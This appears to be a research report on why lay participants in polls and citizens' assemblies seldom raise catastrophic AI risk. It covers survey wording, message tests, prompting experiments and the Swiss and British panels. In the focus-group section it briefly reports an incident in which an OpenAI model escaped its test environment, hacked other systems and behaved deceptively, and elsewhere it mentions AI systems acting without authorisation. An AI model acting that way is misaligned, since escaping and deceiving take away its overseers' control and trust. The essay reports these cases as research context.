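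The closed question is the more useful comparison for AI because its list of answers works as a prompt. If people had merely forgotten about nuclear war, seeing it on the list should have made it a common answer, but it wasn't. This suggests that people gave nuclear war low priority rather than that they lacked a prompt, at least when it had to compete with inflation and unemployment.

Wording matters much more for some other dangers. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues asked each of 906 American adults one of four randomly chosen versions of the question and counted the first problem each person named (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

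| Problem asked about | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment | Nuclear weapons | War and peace in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% | 8% |
| Facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% | 6% |
| Facing the world in the future if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% | 2% | 5% |

The climate was the most common answer to the last version of the question, but someone who saw only the answers to the usual version would conclude that hardly any Americans cared about it. In another experiment, with 3,486 people, Yeager and colleagues varied each part of the wording separately. Changing "country" to "world" raised the share who mentioned the climate by about ten percentage points, and changing "today" to "the future" raised it by about six. Adding "if nothing is done to stop it", which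 was meant to catch people who left out a problem because they expected someone to solve it, raised it by only two.

The share of people who named nuclear weapons never rose above 3%, which is consistent with the 1986 finding that asking about the world doesn't reveal a hidden priority. This is a weak test, though, because the Cold War was long over by 2009 and some people who said "war" may have meant nuclear war.

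It's not clear which of the two AI resembles more. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. At about the same time, only 6% of American voters named AI as one of their top two issues in The Argument's poll. The polls also differ in countries and question format, so the longer time frame is only one possible reason for the gap. If the time frame explains much of the gap, AI is more like the climate, and a county that asks residents about its own current use of AI will hear less about long-term dangers than a body that asks about the world in twenty years.

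### Expecting a catastrophe without thinking about it

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviews more than 50 studies of how Americans responded to the possibility of nuclear war. It reports that people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetimes at about one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Yet most people seldom thought about it. Although 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, very few wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign.

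This is compatible with the *Time* survey, in which 60% said they worried a lot, because a pollster had just mentioned nuclear war to them. Fiske also found that people report fear and worry when someone asks. People's fear of a danger when someone mentions it is a poor guide to how often they think about it.

A one-in-three chance over a lifetime is also less urgent than it sounds. If the risk stays constant over forty years, it is about one in ten per decade (1 − (2/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.096). Someone who held the Pittsburgh view could consistently say that nuclear war was not close enough to be pressing. Opinion on AI seems to follow a similar pattern, since far fewer of Rethink Priorities' respondents expected extinction within ten years than within fifty.

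Americans passed over nuclear war partly because they thought it unlikely or remote. This complicates the low-priority explanation, which implies that likelihood should make no difference. Beliefs about how likely or remote a danger is can change with the news. If AI is similar, an assembly that met after the alarming reports of September 2026 might raise catastrophe more readily than one that met in 2024, even if their members had the same values.

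An AI catastrophe resembles nuclear war in some important ways. People express high concern about both when polls name them but rarely mention either otherwise, and in both cases a small number of powerful people make the decisions. But nuclear weapons did little everyday harm that most people could see, so conversations about them were mostly about nuclear war. AI raises many smaller concerns, such as losing office jobs, which compete with catastrophe in the same discussion. People in the 1980s also knew roughly what a nuclear catastrophe would look like from photographs of Hiroshima, and people today have no such photographs of an AI catastrophe. Both differences should make people less likely to raise an AI catastrophe than a nuclear one.

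Another difference has the opposite effect. An assembly on AI has already set most other political problems aside. The 1986 study is therefore good evidence that people can take a catastrophe seriously and still not call it the country's main problem, but it can't show how they would rank that catastrophe in a discussion already limited to its subject.

### The Seismic survey and message test

The Seismic Foundation, a campaigning non-profit, provides more direct evidence on AI. For its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

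Like the 6% in The Argument's poll, that ranking covers AI as a whole. On particular harms, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also put concern about loss of control at around 60% across various polls, including Seismic's own, which is about the same as the figure for jobs.

The order changed when people had to choose between messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in a maximum difference scaling test of 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. For each question, the person picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting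 a representative, and the one least likely to. A message scores well if people pick it as most likely more often than as least likely, and a score of zero means that the two roughly cancel out.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about existential risk are ineffective with every part of the general public, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

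This is better evidence of low priority than any rating question, because participants could not call every message compelling. But the scores are relative, so the theme that came last might still move many people to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could drag down the average. In the mental health theme, a message about AI being "a good therapist" scored so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it.

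The result also depends on how the test split catastrophe into two themes, existential risk and weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons could kill enough people to count as a catastrophic AI risk, and messages about them beat those about inequality and mental health. So the test is evidence against the appeal of messages about existential risk in particular, but much weaker evidence that people give low priority to mass death from AI.

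People may also say an issue would make them act, but then not act on it or bring it up in a meeting. Jobs came first in a test that asked about political action. Yet in Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues use these results to argue that campaigners should talk about harms such as job loss and danger to children, in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risks. They take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But a result that favors everyday harms supports the campaign they recommend, and it would be good to see a group with no stake in that strategy repeat the test.

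### Proposed causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people might give catastrophe low priority, but most of the evidence comes from topics other than AI. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their proposed psychological mechanisms apply to how people think about AI.

People may leave out a danger because they think it is far off. Of the possible explanations, this is probably the best supported as a description of what people believe, given the answers to Rethink Priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people underestimate exponential growth, which could make rapid progress in AI seem further away than it is. That is plausible, but to show that this belief keeps people from mentioning the danger, researchers would have to change people's expectations about timing and then see what they raise.

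People also engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, but Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 43% of respondents have personally experienced or witnessed many of AI's negative outcomes. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data follow the news closely, so the rise may reflect the amount of coverage more than any personal connection. The job fears in Anthropic's interviews also count against this explanation.

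One proposed cause is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of our own mortality make us defensive, so we dismiss or minimise the message that contains them. There is some evidence that people avoid thinking about nuclear war. Powell reports that when *Newsweek* offered Americans three descriptions of themselves in 1981, 47% said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, and only 18% said they often thought and worried about it. But people might put a danger out of their minds because they can't do anything about it, whether or not the thought of death troubles them.

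For AI, the message test gives some reason to doubt that fear of death leads people to avoid the subject. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, an obvious reminder of death, did better than messages about inequality. Participants in the focus groups on children also kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide. Neither point refutes the theory, which is mainly about one's own death. Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology also found that Americans who see a higher risk from nuclear weapons are more inclined to seek information and talk to others about it. One would expect the reverse if fear of death usually led people to avoid the subject.

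The same researchers describe a kind of fatalism in which people see no point in thinking about a nuclear attack because it would kill them anyway. A sense that nothing can be done is the explanation with the strongest support in the nuclear research. Fiske found that antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views than other Americans. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens acting together could prevent it. Some may have acquired that belief by campaigning, so the correlation doesn't show whether the belief or the activism came first.

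Similar attitudes persisted after the Cold War. The MacArthur Foundation's *Making Nuclear Risk a Salient Social Issue* (2016) summarises a FrameWorks Institute study in which Americans saw nuclear issues as too big and specialised for ordinary people to affect, and expected world leaders to deal with them.

Seismic's respondents described AI and technological change as something that happens to them. This is direct evidence that people feel powerless about AI, but the feeling applies to jobs as much as to extinction, so it can't by itself explain why people put one above the other. The focus groups suggest that the reason may be that a worker who fears for her job can retrain, while someone who fears extinction has no equivalent step to take.

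### Leaving it out as a reasonable choice

Fiske is more sympathetic than these accounts, all of which can make the silence sound like a lack of courage or imagination. She compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying, believes she can't change the odds, and gets on with her life. Some people call this friend brave and others say she is in denial. Fiske argues that staying inactive about nuclear war is "not irrational" if people are right that their activism would achieve nothing.

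The argument carries over well to a short discussion. A participant with two minutes to speak should arguably consider how bad each danger is and also how much the group's advice could reduce it. Roughly, the value of raising a danger is

*harm × reduction in its probability*.

Suppose a participant in a county meeting thinks that an AI catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a faulty county benefits system, and that a recommendation from the meeting has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the faulty system. By her estimates, discussing AI catastrophe is worth as much only if it has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing one. If she believes that the county has no influence over the companies building advanced AI, she would put that chance at zero, and the size of the catastrophe would make no difference. She could consistently rate the danger as very serious in a poll and not raise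 it at the meeting.

The example also shows that the argument is fragile, because it can depend on a chance too small for anyone to tell from zero. A participant who thinks catastrophe is a million times as bad needs only a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing it. People will reasonably differ about whether to act on a chance that small. Fiske notes that informed people disagreed about whether citizens could help prevent nuclear war at all.

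The case for leaving catastrophe out also depends heavily on whom the assembly advises. It is strong for the Snohomish County assembly but weaker for the Belgian panel, because the European Union can regulate AI companies. If participants leave catastrophe out because they think they can't affect it, they should raise it more often when the body that commissioned the assembly has real power over AI development. That power should matter less if they leave it out because it feels remote or frightening.

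Doubt that discussing a danger would be useful is a better reason for not spending an afternoon on it than for never mentioning it. Drafting a recommendation takes hours and fills one of the limited places on the list, but a participant can say in ten seconds that she is afraid of losing control of AI.

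## Whether naming the danger changes what people raise

Experiments suggest that mentioning catastrophic AI risk does much more to make people raise it than to make them treat it as important. People who have just read about extinction from AI name it far more often and consider it more likely, but they still rate AI's other harms as more likely and more worth acting on. The lack of a mention therefore probably explains only part of why lay participants leave catastrophe out.

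### Lists of what could end humanity

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, ran the most direct test in December 2022. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, an online survey recruitment platform, and asked them to rank three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. Each person then read a news article or watched a video about the risk from AI, such as a CNN video that included an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. They then answered the question again.

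About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch put AI on their first list, according to Rethink Priorities. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* (2023) reports that, on average across the items, 40% of participants then added AI or moved it up. Everyone in that 40% must have had AI on their second list, so between 40% and about half of participants named it the second time. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction also rose, from 13.5% to 20.3%.

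The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans, fifty for each of seven media items. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that 12% named AI beforehand. After an item from *The Economist*, 52% added AI or moved it up, compared with about 30% after two items from Fox News. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. That is plausible, but the items also differed in content, and with fifty people per item, each result has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points.

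These effects are large, but the test made them easy to find, since participants had read minutes earlier that AI might wipe out humanity. The Observatory didn't follow up with them later or include a group that read about something else. Perhaps more surprisingly, about half still left AI off their lists.

The question also gives people the idea of extinction and leaves them to think of AI, which is the reverse of what happens in an assembly on AI.

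The Observatory has since asked Americans the same question without showing them anything first. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. The Observatory calls its method rough and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. But with 300 people per survey, chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point rise within a year. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and heavy news coverage of AI systems acting without authorisation caused it. If so, the news has acted as a prompt that lasts longer than a few minutes, and an assembly that meets now may need less prompting than one that met in 2024.

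### Whether catastrophe displaces other harms

Critics of talk about extinction often argue that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this, with 10,800 people in total. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

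Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The third experiment included all three ratings.

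Headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe, though not by much: 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The experiments found little evidence that concern about immediate harms fell. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third experiment, which was larger, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher.

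In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, although the headlines weren't about those harms. Some of the 0.28-point effect may therefore be a general increase in alarm about AI.

These experiments are probably the best evidence that naming catastrophe doesn't change which harms people consider most pressing. In the third experiment, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. Americans in the 1980s saw nuclear war much the same way.

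People can, however, rate one risk higher without rating another lower. An assembly that can keep only five headings has to drop something to make room for catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, noting that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

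### Talks, focus groups and deliberative polls

Few studies have measured opinion before and after people discussed catastrophic AI risk at any length. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

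Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from wide bands, which can exaggerate a change in the median. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

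People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, so how high their estimates were is almost no guide to what the public thinks. The shift among newcomers is more informative, though some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

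In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with a broader range of people, conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it. Many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

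This suggests that the kind of prompt matters a lot. An assembly might pass over an expert's statement that many scientists worry about extinction, but respond quite differently to a description of something that has happened. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the change in responses.

A deliberative poll would be a better test than either. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often change substantially. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held two such polls on AI in late 2025, but neither seems to have measured opinion on loss of control.

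The October poll compared 254 participants with control groups totalling 340 people. Its topics came from a Colorado law on automated decisions and included work, health care, housing and consumer rights, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were more open to riskier uses if, for example, users had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Wanting that approval is a request for human oversight, the weakest step on the scale of remarks about catastrophe.

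A future poll could separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. South Korea did this in 2017, when a panel considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that the organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of deliberation. If a panel on AI first mentioned loss of control in the second survey, the briefing would be the cause. If it first did so in the third, members probably heard about it from each other or from the experts they questioned. Panels can also learn of the danger outside their briefing, as the People's Panel on AI did by following a summit on frontier risk.

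### Priority and policy support

Even when people agree that AI could cause extinction, some don't want it to take priority. Rethink Priorities showed Americans a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed, or about 9% of everyone asked, wrote in their own words that other priorities were more important. Climate change was a common example.

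Asking people what they would do produces a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Existential risk also came last in the American message test, though the scores in both studies are only relative.

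Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports a University of Oxford master's project that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. A frightening article raised the share who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and increased support for a six-month pause the most. Both the frightening article and a hopeful one made people slightly more inclined to start a conversation about AI's risks in the next six months.

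People may support the same policies without fearing catastrophe. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found support for six safety measures whether or not participants worried about catastrophic risks. So if an assembly recommends testing advanced AI systems, or a way to switch them off, readers can't tell from the recommendation alone whether its members were thinking of extinction.

### Release and suggestion

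A prompt can lead people to voice a concern they already hold, or it can create one by suggesting what the organisers want to hear. Only the first supports the explanation that people don't raise catastrophic risk because nobody prompts them to.

A British survey shows how hard the two are to separate. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to name three likely causes of human extinction, and estimated from their answers that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with the 17% who chose it from YouGov's list in 2023. Climate change fell from 58% without a list to 38% with one, partly because people picked fewer items from the list. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for AI's higher figure with a list. People may not think of AI until they see it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so because it sounds silly, until its presence on a list makes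 it an acceptable answer. The second explanation would clearly be release, but the first could be either.

Knowing what people believed before the prompt would help explain its effect. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants privately rate loss of control as a serious worry several weeks before a meeting, and that 30 people raise it after a speaker mentions it. If 25 of the 30 come from the worried 40 and only five from the other 60, the speaker mostly led people to voice a concern they already had. If 12 come from the worried 40 and 18 from the others, the rate is 30% in both groups, and prior belief made no difference to who raised it.

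Other observations would also help:

| Observation | If the prompt released a concern | If the prompt created one |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons people give in their own words | Include points and examples missing from the material | Mostly repeat the material |
| What people raise several weeks later, without a new prompt | Many still raise the danger | Few do |
| A control group prompted with another danger | Mentions of that danger rise much less if few people took it seriously before | Mentions of that danger rise about as much |

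Persistence is the least decisive of these because people can forget a concern they have held for years, and a good argument can create a lasting concern in someone who had never considered the danger. The latter may have happened with the Harvard newcomers. The first survey had already named extinction, so any existing concern should have shown up before Soares spoke, and the later rise probably reflects his talk.

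Studies without a comparison group can't show whether naming the danger changes what people raise. Wilson asked 100 Americans to read a short text about catastrophic AI risk, and 79% said it had increased their concern, but anyone who has just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Asking people for a probability has a related weakness. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a discussion of its December 2025 survey, Existential Risk Observatory notes that many people would give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk at all.

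The best evidence that labeling something a danger can sway people comes from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2024. In its main round, 500 people estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. One argument was a dummy, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but saying only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that people found it among the most compelling, though it ranked third from last at raising estimates. Overall, 20% of participants raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, but it shows that some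 people respond to being told that something is an argument for danger, whatever it says.

Research on other risks has used better designs. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans write stories with an AI system about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. One control group read an expert's story about the same problem. Both groups could guess what the study was about, so comparing them helps rule out a wish to please the researchers as the explanation. Another control group used the system to write about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated writing, the personal stories made cuts to science funding feel much closer to people's own lives (by 0.80 standard deviations) but had no clear effect on their support for funding. For cyberattacks on satellites, a less polarising subject, both measures changed substantially. Researchers could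 use the same controls to study AI risk and add an open question about what worries people.

The focus groups offer a slight hint that naming the danger lets people voice ideas they already had. After hearing about the escaped OpenAI model, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. They had evidently come across the idea of machines turning on people long before the focus groups. But the second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, so Engagious may have prompted the mentions of films as well.

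## What citizens' assemblies and panels put on the list

All forty members of the Swiss citizens' assembly on AI had first answered a survey, which allows an unusually direct comparison between survey answers and the agenda people set. Survey respondents chose preventing uncontrolled AI as a political priority more than twice as often as preventing unemployment. The assembly then made work one of its five issues but did not give uncontrolled AI an issue of its own.

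Other assemblies and panels have mostly produced similar lists on subjects such as jobs, education and personal data. One British panel, which met during the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, asked for protection against a catastrophe but did not include this request in its recommendations.

### The Swiss survey

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Switzerland's statistical office provided 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in the French-speaking part of the country, and 734 people completed the questionnaire, a response rate of about 10%. The center suspects that short deadlines and the technical subject discouraged people from responding, especially those who felt they knew little about AI. The survey may therefore not represent the region well, but this matters less when comparing it with the assembly, whose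 members came from the same 734 people.

Respondents rated six possible problems with AI, and 63% were very or extremely concerned about the risk that AI becomes too powerful or uncontrollable. That risk ranked fourth, behind malicious uses such as hacking (81%), deepfakes and disinformation (77%) and loss of privacy (65%), and ahead of job losses (59%) and biased decisions (50%).

Another question asked what Switzerland should prioritise in its AI policy, and people could choose up to two options. The report gives each option's share of all choices. *AI, good servant, bad master*, an EPFL AI Center article about the project, gives the share of respondents who chose each of the top three options. Together, these figures imply that people made an average of about 1.87 choices, which is enough to estimate the share of respondents who chose each of the other options.

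| Priority for Swiss AI policy | Share of all choices | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 36.4% | 68% |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 21.8% | 41% |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 21.3% | 40% |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 9.1% | about 17% |
| Economic considerations | 6.2% | about 12% |
| Equitable access | 5.2% | about 10% |

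Uncontrolled AI was only four points ahead of job losses when people rated their concern, but about 23 points ahead when they had to choose. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people worry about losing control of AI but give it low priority. The wording probably helped, though, because the option combined "uncontrolled" with "dangerous" and must have attracted some people who were thinking of hackers or deepfakes.

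About a quarter of respondents, 177 people, were willing and able to attend for four days. They were somewhat better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers drew the forty members from these volunteers at random, with weights to make the group more representative of the population. Of the members, 37.5% had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents.

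The report doesn't include the forty members' answers to the survey. If they were typical of the 734, about 16 had chosen preventing uncontrolled AI as a priority and about seven had chosen preventing unemployment. A random group of forty would include fewer than ten people who had chosen uncontrolled AI only about 2% of the time, so chance in the selection probably doesn't explain what followed. But people who give up two weekends to discuss AI may well have different priorities from those who don't.

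### Four days of meetings

Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in assemblies whose members are chosen by lot, designed and ran the meetings in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center lists the main speakers and the subjects they covered.

| Date | Speakers and subjects | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, on the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of the national parliament, Isabelle Chappuis and Gerhard Andrey, on digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation | Discussed why they had come and how they used AI, agreed rules for discussion, and drafted messages for the report's preamble |
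| 2 November | Salathé, Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ and others on the transition that AI is bringing about | Noted what they had learned, discussed hopes and worries, formulated issues and held a preference vote, which left eight clusters |
| 15 November | None listed | Reduced the eight clusters to five issues and set objectives for each |
| 16 November | None listed | Wrote, debated and approved the proposals |

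Loss of control is not among the listed subjects. It could have come up under regulation or when members questioned the speakers, but nobody seems to have given a talk about it.

Some proposals clearly reflect the talks. Members heard about Swiss initiatives from a professor at EPFL, and later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and the Swiss open-model project Apertus as examples. Other proposals went well beyond the listed subjects, so members were evidently able to raise subjects without a lecture on them. They wanted to tax companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, let authors refuse to have AI use their work, and spend more on sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people keep meeting each other.

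The Swiss members had also had some prompting about uncontrolled AI, since all of them had answered a questionnaire that named the danger twice, once as a concern and once as a possible priority. Lack of prompting can therefore explain its absence only if members had forgotten the questionnaire by November, or if people need a reminder in the room. Either is possible, because the members completed the questionnaire before the organisers selected them, whereas in the experiments where people named AI far more often after reading about extinction, researchers tested people within minutes.

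### What became of uncontrolled AI

On the third day, groups of members chose the five most important of the eight clusters and could propose merging closely linked ones. The assembly merged some clusters and set one issue aside as a separate theme. Since eight clusters became five, two must have been merged into others, unless members also split one.

It would be useful to know which issue they set aside, but the organisers don't name it in either the English translation or the French version, which EPFL AI Center treats as authoritative. They explain only that members could take up parts of the issue elsewhere. The summary of the exit survey doesn't identify it either. It covers the organisers' neutrality, the quality of discussion, satisfaction with the report and changes in members' attitudes to AI.

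Uncontrolled AI may have been the issue that members set aside, which would mean they discussed it and judged other issues more important. Or they may have merged it with another issue, most likely the one on responsible practices, which includes a proposal for an independent body to check that AI meets ethical standards.

It's also possible that uncontrolled AI was never one of the eight issues. Small groups drew up the issues on the second afternoon, and a worry that only one or two people in each group mentioned could have been dropped then. The notes from that afternoon would show which explanation is right.

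The preamble is the best remaining clue, because members could put a general message in it without devising a proposal. The EPFL AI Center describes it as a summary of members' spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly. Besides requesting limits on autonomous decisions, members observed that AI is developing very quickly, perhaps too quickly for politics to keep up. That observation hints at a stronger worry than a wish for oversight would.

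The organisers understood the request for limits in everyday terms. Their article on the project presents the central message as opposition to autonomous decisions that weaken individual choice or create dependency, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* similarly refers to "meaningful human control". They're probably right, since the same preamble urges people to keep human friends and not to treat AI as human. Members who feared a permanent loss of control could have said so in the preamble, and if many had, the summary would probably mention it. But whoever condensed forty people's comments into about a page could easily have left out one or two such remarks.

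### Why work got an issue of its own

The assembly's task may have favoured subjects for which proposals are easier to write. Members had to set clear, practical objectives for each issue, then write proposals for society and for politicians. This is fairly easy for employment, because Switzerland already has unemployment insurance to adapt and training schemes to expand. It is harder for uncontrolled AI, particularly in a country that few people expect to produce the most powerful systems.

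This fits the view that participants leave out dangers they think they can't affect, but there are two reasons to doubt that view. When asked what *Switzerland* should prioritise, 40% of survey respondents still chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, so many presumably thought their government could do something about it. The assembly also asked for an international legal framework to protect copyright from AI, so it could have asked for an international agreement on keeping AI under control.

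Members' fears may also have eased. In the exit survey, which 39 of the 40 completed, members reported a more favourable view of AI on average than at the start, and the change was statistically significant. If much of that change came during the first weekend, members were less worried when they chose their issues than when they filled in the questionnaire. Checking this would require repeating the questions about concern after the talks, and the summary includes no such results.

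Other subjects besides uncontrolled AI also changed standing between the survey and the assembly's list. Data protection was by far the most popular priority in the survey, yet it shared an issue with ethical standards and cybercrime on the list. Traceability and copyright became an issue although neither was among the survey's six concerns. An assembly's list seems to differ from survey priorities quite generally, so it would be a mistake to assume that catastrophe was left off for reasons peculiar to that subject.

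Some of the 40% who chose "uncontrolled or dangerous AI" may have been afraid of hackers, and the assembly's proposal for a federal task force on cybercrime could satisfy them. The final list doesn't address the concern of those who meant "uncontrolled", and the survey can't show how many there were.

### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The campaign group Connected by Data organised a panel of lay people to follow the summit and attend the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London the same week. More than 490 people volunteered, and the Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lot, chose twelve from across England. They were aged 22 to 70, and some knew almost nothing about AI.

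A panel of twelve can easily miss a minority concern. If one person in twenty would raise catastrophic AI risk unprompted, a panel of twelve has about a 46% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 87% for an assembly of forty.

The panel met online for two hours before the week in London, and the organisers asked members which AI issues were already on their minds. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) lists health care, social media, manipulated information, reliance on AI, employment and safety. Under safety, members asked how safe AI was and whether it could get into the wrong hands. The organisers also asked members for one word to describe how they felt, and the answers included "frightened" and "trepidation".

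This was the most open part of the process because the panel had not yet heard the London speakers, though members knew they would be following a summit on AI safety. The remark about the wrong hands is hard to place on the four-step scale of remarks about catastrophe because it concerns misuse but doesn't show whether the person was imagining a fraudster or a terrorist with a biological weapon.

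In London, members began with a debate on whether the current conversation about AI safety was the right one. The speakers included Nick Clegg of Meta and the journalist Madhumita Murgia. Members then discussed what they had heard with Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (Davies, 2023) records early questions about trust, privacy, biased data and whether AI can have common sense. It does not mention extinction or loss of control, even though the session on safety would have been a natural time to raise them.

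The next day members tried out AI tools and met scientists. Many were surprised that ChatGPT had no information about events after early 2022. A facilitator concluded that understanding AI's limits seemed to make members more hopeful, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023). Attitudes changed similarly in Switzerland. Such an effect can depend heavily on timing, because a chatbot with outdated information makes an AI takeover seem remote. A panel that tried today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, might come away with a different impression.

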